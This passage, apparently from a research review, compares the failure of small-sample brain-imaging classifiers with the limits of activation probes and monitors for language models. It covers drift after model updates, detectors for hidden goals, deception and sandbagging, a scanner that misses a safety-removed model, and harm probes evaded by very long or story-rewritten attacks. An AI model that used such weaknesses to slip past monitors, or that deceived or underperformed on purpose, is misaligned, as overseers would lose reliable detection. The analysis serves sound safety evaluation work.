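A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but it costs a probe little. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations, each with spread σ in every direction, and that their centres are a distance D apart. A probe pointing from one centre to the other separates them by d = D/σ. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, then

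AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Now suppose that an update turns the line between the centres by an angle θ while the probe stays where it was. The distance between the centres along the probe shrinks to D cos θ, but the spread is still σ, so the separation becomes d cos θ. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.93, this gives:

| Rotation | Share of separation kept (cos θ) | AUROC |
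|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.92 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

Unrelated directions would be almost at right angles, so a successor whose direction has turned by 35 degrees is still close to its base.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, which leaves its scores unchanged. The successors were also easier to classify than their bases. A new probe outperformed the old one on every successor, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the rotation did hurt the old probe's performance, but the clearer separation roughly made up for it.

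The rotation wasn't specific to safety, since distillation also rotated most of the 38 other directions Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", by similar amounts. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. The results don't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the distilled Math model extends to a drop of 0.045, and Tsatsos considers these intervals too narrow. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints trained that way had barely changed from their bases.

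### Why the two results differ

The amount of training can't explain why Duan found more damage, because DeepSeek's distillation was a far heavier update than a LoRA correction. The content of the training may matter more. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on several datasets. On a logarithmic scale, training on safety data moved a probe's false positive rate more than five times as far from its target as training on general instructions did. The damage was greatest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400. However, they did only one training run per dataset.

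The property the probe detects explains more. Duan's XSTest probes used the same prompts as Tsatsos, and their median AUROC fell by only 0.005. Tsatsos tested nothing like Duan's probes for personal information, which accounted for 360 of the 768 large losses.

However, XSTest probes aren't always stable. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. For probes that used angles relative to anchor texts across several layers, AUROC fell by at most 0.042 on the smaller model and 0.012 on the larger one.

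The labels for the XSTest probe record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, although Duan calls the probe a "refusal-compliance" monitor and concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make its monitor stale. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that probes for true statements trained on the Llama-3.1-8B base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned model, scoring within four percentage points of that model's own probes on all six test datasets. The direction that controls refusal did not transfer. The instruction-tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. This experiment tested control of refusal rather than detection, but it suggests that training can replace the mechanism behind a behaviour while leaving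 the model's representation of the text largely intact.

Which tokens the probe reads may also matter. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers, where fine-tuning for new answers could have the most effect. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. Shire and Kim usually averaged all the tokens of the user's message, and updates hardly changed AUROC. When they used the last token instead, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, although they had also chosen a new layer for that test.

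### Stable rankings and shifting thresholds

Duan and Tsatsos mainly measured AUROC, which stays the same if an update shifts or stretches all the scores together. The share of scores above a fixed threshold, however, can change a lot. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 1, the same threshold flags about 9%, and if the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, it flags about 13%.

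Shire and Kim measured this effect in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

The largest increase in the false positive rate, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came from instruction-tuning Mistral-7B, which also raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 40% to 79%. Updating Mistral's instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2 cut the false positive rate by about 95% and lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%. A developer checking only AUROC would have missed both changes. The probes in Tsatsos's study shifted similarly. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign but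 alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

Thresholds moved most often when the update started from a base model. In Shire and Kim's first set, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine such comparisons. In their second set, where most updates started from a model that already had some post-training, it at least doubled or halved in only three of nine. The sets also differed in data and prompt format, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in probes for whether a model recognises a test. The probe directions for the post-trained versions of OLMo had a cosine of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7 billion parameters) and 0.83 (32 billion) with the base model's direction.

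Duan's realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it on the nine comparisons in their first set, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine with a flexible linear map, and in six with a rotation. They got better results by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the scores, which brought the average false positive rate within 2% of its target in every case. This requires no new labels, but it doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

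### Training that changes the disposition

Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested whether a detector of a disposition still works after training that changes the disposition. Their labels describe prompts, so the labels stay correct however the model changes. Suppose a probe detects a hidden goal, and its score falls after the developer trains the model to be honest. The training may have removed the goal, or it may have changed the activations so that the probe detects the goal less well, even though the goal remains. Duan's test can't distinguish these cases, because the labelled examples needed to train a new probe for the goal can't be obtained from the updated model.

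Running the same prompts through both versions of a model resembles the travelling-subject design, in which the same volunteers are scanned on different scanners. But a new scanner doesn't change the volunteers' brains, while a model update can change both the measurement and the disposition being measured. Realignment could even hide a real change, because it maps the new model's activations back towards those of the old model, which had the goal.

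*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Researchers trained Llama models on preferences using a lie detector, then measured how much deception went undetected. A detector that read the original model's activations and a new one trained on the updated model's activations gave the same results within error. Using the original model to read the text avoids drift, but it can reveal only what the text contains, not what has changed inside the new model. The detector also barely recognised lies the model told without being instructed to, which are the most relevant to a disposition.

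*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested deception probes on eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known bad behaviour. The median AUROC was about 0.9, but only 0.60 to 0.64 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers trained new probes on each altered model, so the results don't show whether a probe trained before the alteration would still work afterwards.

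## Small samples, too many features and flexible analysis

A classifier can fail on new cases even when the scanner, the clinic and the language model stay the same. When it learns from few cases with thousands of features each, some features will match the labels by chance. A classifier that relies on those features looks accurate in the study but does badly on new cases.

Suppose a study scans 17 patients and 17 healthy volunteers and measures 6,670 connections in each person, none of them related to the illness. With 34 people, a chance correlation between a connection and the diagnosis typically has a magnitude of about 0.17. But if the connections vary independently, the strongest of the 6,670 correlations will be around 0.6. With 3,400 people, the strongest would be only about 0.065.

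Combining features makes this worse. A linear rule with 33 features can almost always separate 34 people perfectly, however the labels are assigned, so perfect accuracy on the people used to fit the rule is no evidence that it works. Cross-validation avoids this problem only if the held-out people did not influence any earlier choice, including which features to keep.

### A classifier for suicidal thoughts

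Just, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts*, reported a classifier that identified young people with suicidal thoughts from brain activity recorded while participants thought about words such as "death". The study did not use resting connectivity, but it also had few participants and many features. According to Scientific American's *Could a Machine Identify Suicidal Thoughts?*, the classifier correctly identified 15 of 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of 17 controls, an accuracy of 91%.

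Other researchers soon questioned the sample size. Dukart and colleagues (2021) called for strict nested cross-validation, in which researchers choose every setting without using the test participants, and for replication in held-out data. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) recounts that Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected the choice of features had used data from the held-out participants. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania tried to replicate the results and could not. The two submitted their critique in the summer of 2020, and the original authors retracted the paper in April 2023. In their notice, they wrote that the method had overestimated accuracy because its features were "tuned to that particular dataset".

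The small sample alone doesn't explain the 91%. If a fixed classifier gets 31 of 34 new people right, the exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 76% to 98%. The same laboratory's larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), compared 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 65 healthy ones. Its accuracy was much lower, about 57% to 61% according to *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026).

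A rule that labelled everyone suicidal would be correct for 57.8% of these 154 people. If the reported figures are ordinary accuracy, the classifier hardly improves on that rule; if they are balanced accuracy, they show a weak signal. Only the suicide-related words distinguished the groups, which is some evidence that the signal is real. But the researchers excluded another 77 people, a third of the initial participants, because their minds had wandered during the task. The controls also had no history of mental illness, so the classifier may partly detect depression or anxiety instead of suicidal thoughts.

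### Which leaks inflate accuracy most

Data leakage occurs when a classifier receives information about the test cases during training. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced leaks and measured the effect of each. They used resting connectivity to predict attention problems, reasoning test scores and age. In one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people, the correlations between predicted and actual values without leakage were 0.01 for attention problems, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.80 for age. The table gives the change in each correlation.

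| Mistake | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing connections using the test participants too | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Accidentally duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing the effects of other variables using everyone's data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Selecting brain connections using the full dataset, including the test participants, made a model that could not predict attention problems appear to predict them with a correlation of 0.48. Many of the connections selected this way match the test participants' scores by chance, which inflates the test result. The inflation was greatest where the real signal was weakest, which is a problem for psychiatric diagnosis. It was smallest in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children.

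Correcting for site using the training and test data together changed the correlation by at most 0.01. The effect of leakage varied more in small samples. With 100 participants, splitting families between the training and test data changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25.

In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited a more extreme case, an autism classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.999, and found five leaks. After they closed all five, balanced accuracy fell to 0.632. Most of the drop came from two questionnaire datasets that the original analysis had treated as extra sites. In both, the "diagnosis" was whether a person's answers to ten questions added up to more than a cutoff, and the classifier had those answers. Fitting the site correction on all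 sites accounted for a drop of only 0.013, in line with Rosenblatt and colleagues' findings.

Ubaida and colleagues also showed how much a network can memorise. They trained a network to detect autism using half the participants, then tried to infer from its outputs who had been in that half. This inference had an AUROC of 0.710, whereas the network detected autism in the other half with an AUROC of 0.610.

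### Why published accuracy falls as samples grow

Cross-validation without leaks can still give a very imprecise answer. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 75% and researchers test it on 100 people. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points, so 90% of results fall within about 7 points of the truth. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, showed that the real errors are larger, because the training data vary as well and the tests within one study are not independent. Combining simulations with results from real brain scans, Varoquaux suggests these margins:

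| People in the study | Margin of error for accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The median sample size in 642 brain-imaging studies was 89. Many researchers estimate the error in a model's measured accuracy from how much accuracy varies across cross-validation folds, which makes the error margins too narrow because the folds share most of their training data.

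A wide margin of error also means researchers can gain more by trying several analyses. Varoquaux took scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so no method should have beaten 50% accuracy. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. With only four sessions, the best reached 71%, so a researcher who tried them all and reported only that one would have published a positive result from data with no signal.

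Selective publication can also inflate the accuracy reported by small studies. Suppose that many teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% on 30 people, and that journals publish only results significantly better than chance. To be published, a team needs at least 20 correct answers out of 30. About 29% of teams will reach that number, and their average accuracy will be 71%. If each team tested the same classifier on 1,000 people instead, nearly all of them would be published and their average accuracy would be 60%.

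Varoquaux found that reported accuracy tends to fall as sample size grows across several reviews of the field, though not among the depression studies in one review, none of which was large. Larger samples are also more varied, which could make diagnosis harder. The two explanations are hard to separate because few researchers have run the same analysis on both a small uniform group and a large mixed one.

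### Brain-wide association studies

A brain-wide association study looks for correlations between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or symptoms. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) measured the size of these correlations in three collections of scans from about 50,000 people in total. In the main analysis, of 3,928 children aged 9 to 10, the median correlation had a magnitude of 0.01. The top 1% exceeded 0.06, which corresponds to 0.36% of the variation between people, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

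The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that the 99% interval for a correlation in a sample that small is ±0.52, so two studies of the same question can easily reach opposite conclusions. A correlation also has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant with 25 people, which is more than twice the largest correlation that replicated. Stricter significance thresholds, the usual protection against false positives, select even more exaggerated results. About 5% of results replicated in samples below 500, and 25% did with nearly 2,000 people.

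These figures describe single brain measures. Methods that combine many measures did better, but their average correlation fell from 0.46 in the data used for fitting to 0.17 in new data.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that 0.46 was not a valid estimate, because Marek and colleagues had calculated it on the same people they used to fit the model. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the scores, the method still gave a correlation of about 0.5 without cross-validation, and adding cross-validation removed the inflation. Using a different method on scans of young adults from a single scanner, they found that 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tested. They warned against generalising from such a uniform, high-quality dataset.

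*Reply to* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023), by the original researchers, applied Spisak and colleagues' code to 64 pairings of a brain measure with a characteristic, using data from children at 21 sites. With 1,000 people for training, 31% of the pairings replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. The reply also pointed out that Spisak and colleagues had tested only age and five closely related cognitive measures, which are easier to predict than mental health.

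Spisak and colleagues are right that strong effects need fewer people and that cross-validation gives a fair estimate for one fixed analysis, but it doesn't for the best of many analyses. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite an autism prediction contest in which cross-validated accuracy kept improving as researchers spent longer with the data, while the models that scored best did worse on data the organisers had held back. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) report that better study design, and not only a larger sample, makes these associations more replicable.

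A result that replicates may still be useless for diagnosis. Winter and colleagues' best classifier for resting-state scans reached a correlation of about 0.23. Testing a fixed classifier that good would need only about 150 people for an 80% chance of a significant result, but its accuracy would be too low to help individual patients.

### Many prompts but few models

AI researchers can easily run a probe on 100,000 prompts, so they rarely lack test cases for a detector of harmful requests within one model. But the strength of their evidence that the detector will work on the next model depends mainly on how many models they have tested.

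Suppose they test it on k models with m prompts each and mark every verdict right or wrong. Verdicts on the same model tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between models, and σ² is the variance of a single verdict. The variance of the overall accuracy is then

variance = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is known as the design effect. Independent verdicts would have a variance of σ²/n, so the results are as informative as this many independent verdicts:

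n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 5 models, 1,000 prompts each and ρ = 0.2, this gives 5,000/200.8, or about 25.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Effective cases if ρ = 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 |

Adding prompts can't raise the effective number above k/ρ, which is 25 for five models with ρ = 0.2. That value of ρ is only an example. With ρ = 0.05, the first row would give 98 effective cases, and five models are too few to estimate ρ well. The formula also treats the models as independent, so it overstates the effective number if several belong to one family.

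Each model counts as only one case when testing a detector of hidden goals. Suppose a detector catches all of 10 independent models that have a hidden goal. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so the detector could still miss about one model in four. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 models without a miss, and 1% would take 299.

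Researchers can make model organisms far more quickly than psychiatrists can recruit patients, but 59 fine-tuned copies of one base model would be much less informative than 59 independent models.

### A scanner tested on 14 models

Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) checks whether someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training. It measures the distance, in standard deviations, between the model's activations for harmful and benign content (*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, 2026). Safety training tends to increase this distance, so a small value suggests that the training is missing. The researchers tested AMS on 14 versions of models from four families, setting the thresholds for each version without using that version's data. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%).

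The exact 95% interval for 10 correct out of 14 runs from 42% to 92%, and guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 9% of the time. The interval is probably too narrow, because versions from the same family resemble each other. With an average of 3.5 versions per family and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.2, the 14 versions are equivalent to about 9 independent ones.

The separation estimates were also imprecise. Their 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, and many crossed the threshold for passing. By comparison, models without safety training had separations of 0.5 to 1.4, while one Llama model with its weights edited to disable refusals still had a separation of 3.33.

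More test models would not fix the failure on DarkIdol, a model fine-tuned to remove its restrictions. It had a separation of 5.45 and an unchanged refusal direction, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests. The researchers conclude that probing activations alone can't detect this kind of change.

In another altered model, from the Gemma family, the separation stayed high but the refusal direction had rotated about 33 degrees from the original (a cosine of 0.84). AMS has a second check that detects such rotations. However, Tsatsos found that ordinary distillation rotated a similar safety direction by 31 to 35 degrees, so this check might also flag harmless updates.

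### Monitoring a model while it is fine-tuned

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, report much better results for a detector that monitors a model throughout training. They first find seven directions in the original model's activations, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the average activation under system prompts that encourage the trait minus the average under prompts that discourage it.

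Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation h̄ has moved along each direction d:

movement along a trait = (h̄ now − h̄ before training) · d

A regression predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%. The true rate comes from an AI judge's ratings of the model's answers.

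Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate monitor for each of four models, then tested each one on three new training datasets. Of the 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training), 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe. The best version of the monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and falsely flagged 5 safe ones (2.0%).

The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole runs, which gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the miss rate. But the runs come from just four models, and each monitor was calibrated on the same model it was tested on. The interval therefore applies to new training data on a model used in calibration, not to a new model. When they applied monitors from the four models to a larger one, Qwen 2.5 14B, without recalibrating, the ranking of the regression methods reversed.

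| Regression method | Misses, familiar models | False alarms, familiar models | Misses, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 94.5% |
| Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 34.5% |

The random forest was the best method on familiar models, but it missed every dangerous checkpoint on the new model Qwen 14B. Recalibrating it on Qwen 14B cut its miss rate to 16.4%. It transferred well to Phi-4, the other new model, so transfer doesn't always fail, but two models are too few to estimate how often it does.

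The signal seems to reflect harmful content and not just training in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models on either dangerous or benign answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Benign training also moved the activations considerably, but the monitors gave false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. The monitors needed dangerous examples for calibration. Without any of the harmful-advice datasets, they missed 7.6%, and without the extreme-sports data as well, they missed 68%.

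In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised the alarm when misalignment appeared. It was early in four and late in four. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, perhaps because it measures change from that point, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and give no assurance that the monitor works on deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise evaluations. Their tests therefore do not cover a developer's search for a goal that a model already has and conceals.

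### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Probe designers have as much freedom in their analysis as brain-imaging researchers. A useless detector that guesses at random whether each of 10 models has a hidden goal will be right about at least eight of them 5.5% of the time. If researchers try all 32 layers and report the best, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.945³², or about 84%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it would still be about 25% if the 32 layers amounted to five independent attempts. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing each layer before fine-tuning, according to how strongly its trait directions could change the model's answers.

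The choice of tokens can matter even more. One researcher trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations for honest and deceptive role-play answers, then tested them on 912 answers to other questions, some of them examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The probe that averaged activations over the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.221, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The probe that used only the last four tokens had an AUROC of 0.577.

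The researcher then replaced every answer with a short sentence that differed only in the option it named. This raised the AUROC of the whole-answer probe to 0.428 and lowered that of the four-token probe to 0.385. Someone who tried only one probe would conclude that a uniform format helps or hurts depending on which probe they chose.

The researcher had picked the four-token window on another Llama model and fixed the analysis before running this test, so the contrast is unlikely to come from trying many windows. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448 that reflects only variation among the 912 answers. The confirmatory test used a single model and texts from an existing dataset rather than Llama's own output, so nobody yet knows how often the choice of tokens reverses a result in other models.

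## New tasks and deployment settings

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would get better on medication. Their models had some success with new patients from the same trial but were barely better than chance in other trials. The models used symptom scores, medical history and blood tests instead of brain scans, so scanner differences can't explain the failure. A probe's setting changes in a similar way when the model it monitors stays the same but receives longer prompts, works as an agent or lies in a new way.

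### Predictions that stayed within one trial

Chekroud and colleagues had data on 1,513 patients from five trials. All five compared an antipsychotic with a placebo, used the same symptom scale and measured patients again after four weeks. Their patients differed more. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The researchers fitted models to 217 predictors per patient using elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero. They tested how well the models predicted remission.

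| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

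Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, or that the trials may not have recorded the information that matters. The outcome may also depend on details of a trial, such as its recruitment and treatment protocol. A model can't learn the effect of these details from a single trial, because they are the same for every patient in it.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler explanation for the poor results of Chekroud and colleagues, that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials, including the same five, and drew both training and test patients from the whole pool, so differences between trials could not lower the accuracy. With 33 predictors, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) reached a balanced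 accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered this to 0.53, so useless predictors alone can produce results as poor as those of Chekroud and colleagues. With the 33 predictors and 4,384 training patients, a combination of five methods reached 0.68 on three further trials.

Useless predictors can't easily explain the drop from 0.60 within a trial to 0.54 outside it, because the models used the same 217 predictors in both tests. But the 0.60 is probably somewhat too high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same cross-validation that produced it, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from real differences between trials.

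Other models have transferred between groups of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained either on 594 people with established schizophrenia or on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. They predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62.4% to 69% when trained and tested within one group, and 63.5% to 65.7% when tested on the other. These accuracies are modest, but they changed little between groups.

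### People who do not fit the profile

A model can also work for most people in a sample and consistently fail for the rest. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) used brain connectivity to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive tests and did better than chance on 14. They trained each model 100 times on different subsets of participants. The models classified most people correctly almost every time and a smaller group wrongly almost every time.

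People in the smaller group had scores that were unusual for their background. For example, participants with more education tended to score higher, and the models often misclassified people with little education and high scores, or a lot of education and low scores. The results were similar for age, race and head movement in the scanner. Greene and colleagues had not given the models any of this information, so the models had apparently learned connectivity patterns that correlate with it.

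The same thing happened across datasets. Models trained on the correctly classified people in a Yale dataset did worse than chance on the misclassified people in a dataset from the University of California, Los Angeles, and vice versa. When the researchers swapped the connections that counted towards a high score with those that counted towards a low one, accuracy on the misclassified people rose to 64%, and to 76% in the same test with Yale and a third dataset. Reversing a model always improves its accuracy on people it misclassified, but here the model and the list of misclassified people came from different datasets. The models in both datasets had learned a similar profile of a typical high scorer.

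The models had learned more than background characteristics, since connectivity was still related to test scores in most cases after Greene and colleagues controlled for those characteristics. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) report in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data* that such predictions can also hold up across varied samples.

A probe can learn a profile too, just as it can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. If the deceptive answers in its training data are more dramatic than the honest ones, the probe may miss a lie told in plain language.

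### Short and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how changing only the length of the prompt affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost all of the 3,175 training prompts were single requests of fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long harmful prompts for testing, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

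One common design, the attention probe, gives each token j a value vⱼ for how harmful it looks and a weight aⱼ for how much it counts. The score is the weighted average:

score = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a value of 10 and a weight of 20, and every other token has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the score is (10,000 − 450)/(1,000 + 450), or about 6.6. In a prompt of 500,000 tokens, it is (10,000 − 499,950)/(1,000 + 499,950), or about −1. The score falls because the additional harmless tokens outweigh the unchanged request.

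Using the highest token value as the score avoids this dilution, because the score stays at 10 however long the prompt is. But longer harmless prompts then have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 500,000-token prompt 39% of the time. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and using the highest average, so that a single odd token matters less.

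The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests. The last column covers attacks that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
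| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe missed only 10% of short attacks, so its failure was specific to long ones. Kramár and colleagues could fix it either by changing how the probe combines tokens or by training it on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also led to taking maximum values, and its best design missed 4.8% of long attacks.

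The new design has to be tested on harmless prompts as well as attacks, because a larger version of the highest-token probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The fixes for prompt length helped much less with other changes. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data had only 41 of them. It also missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, almost as many as the plain attention probe. Another probe missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Developers can vary prompt length in advance, but attackers can keep looking for new ways to phrase a request.

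### From role-play to other kinds of deception

A deception probe may have to recognise lies that differ greatly from those in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for role-play answers, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. They then tested the probe on three other tasks. In two, Confirm and Report, a model conceals insider trading, and in the third it deliberately underperforms on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on the underperformance task.

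The activations contained enough information for a probe to do better. Probes trained on each of the three tasks scored between 0.869 and 0.950, using only 100 directions that Yoo and Skapars had found in the role-play data. The role-play probe had learned the wrong combination of those directions.

Yoo and Skapars found the directions by principal component analysis. After rescaling the numbers in the activations to a common spread, this method finds the direction u₁ along which the role-play activations vary most. It then finds the direction u₂, at right angles to u₁, along which they vary most, and so on. Each activation h has a coordinate on each of these components,

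zₖ = uₖ·(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average role-play activation. A probe that uses only a chosen set S of components has the score

s = Σ wₖzₖ + b, summed over the components k in S

Dropping components can improve transfer. Suppose one component reflects how theatrical an answer is, and another reflects whether the answer contradicts what the model knows. In role-play, deceptive answers are at (3, 1) and honest ones at (−3, −1), so a difference-of-means probe has weights in the ratio 3 to 1. In a new task, the deceptive answers are less theatrical than the honest ones, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively. With weights of 3 and 1, the probe scores the deceptive answers −2 and the honest ones 2, so it ranks them backwards. With only the contradiction component, it scores them 1 and −1 and ranks them correctly.

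To find out which components transfer, Yoo and Skapars started with none and added them one at a time. At each step, they retrained the probe on role-play data with each remaining component in turn, and kept the one that most improved AUROC on the new task. They stopped when no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The search chose between 8 and 15 components on average, depending on the task. On examples the search had not used, these components raised the role-play probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 for Report and from 0.606 to 0.832 for underperformance.

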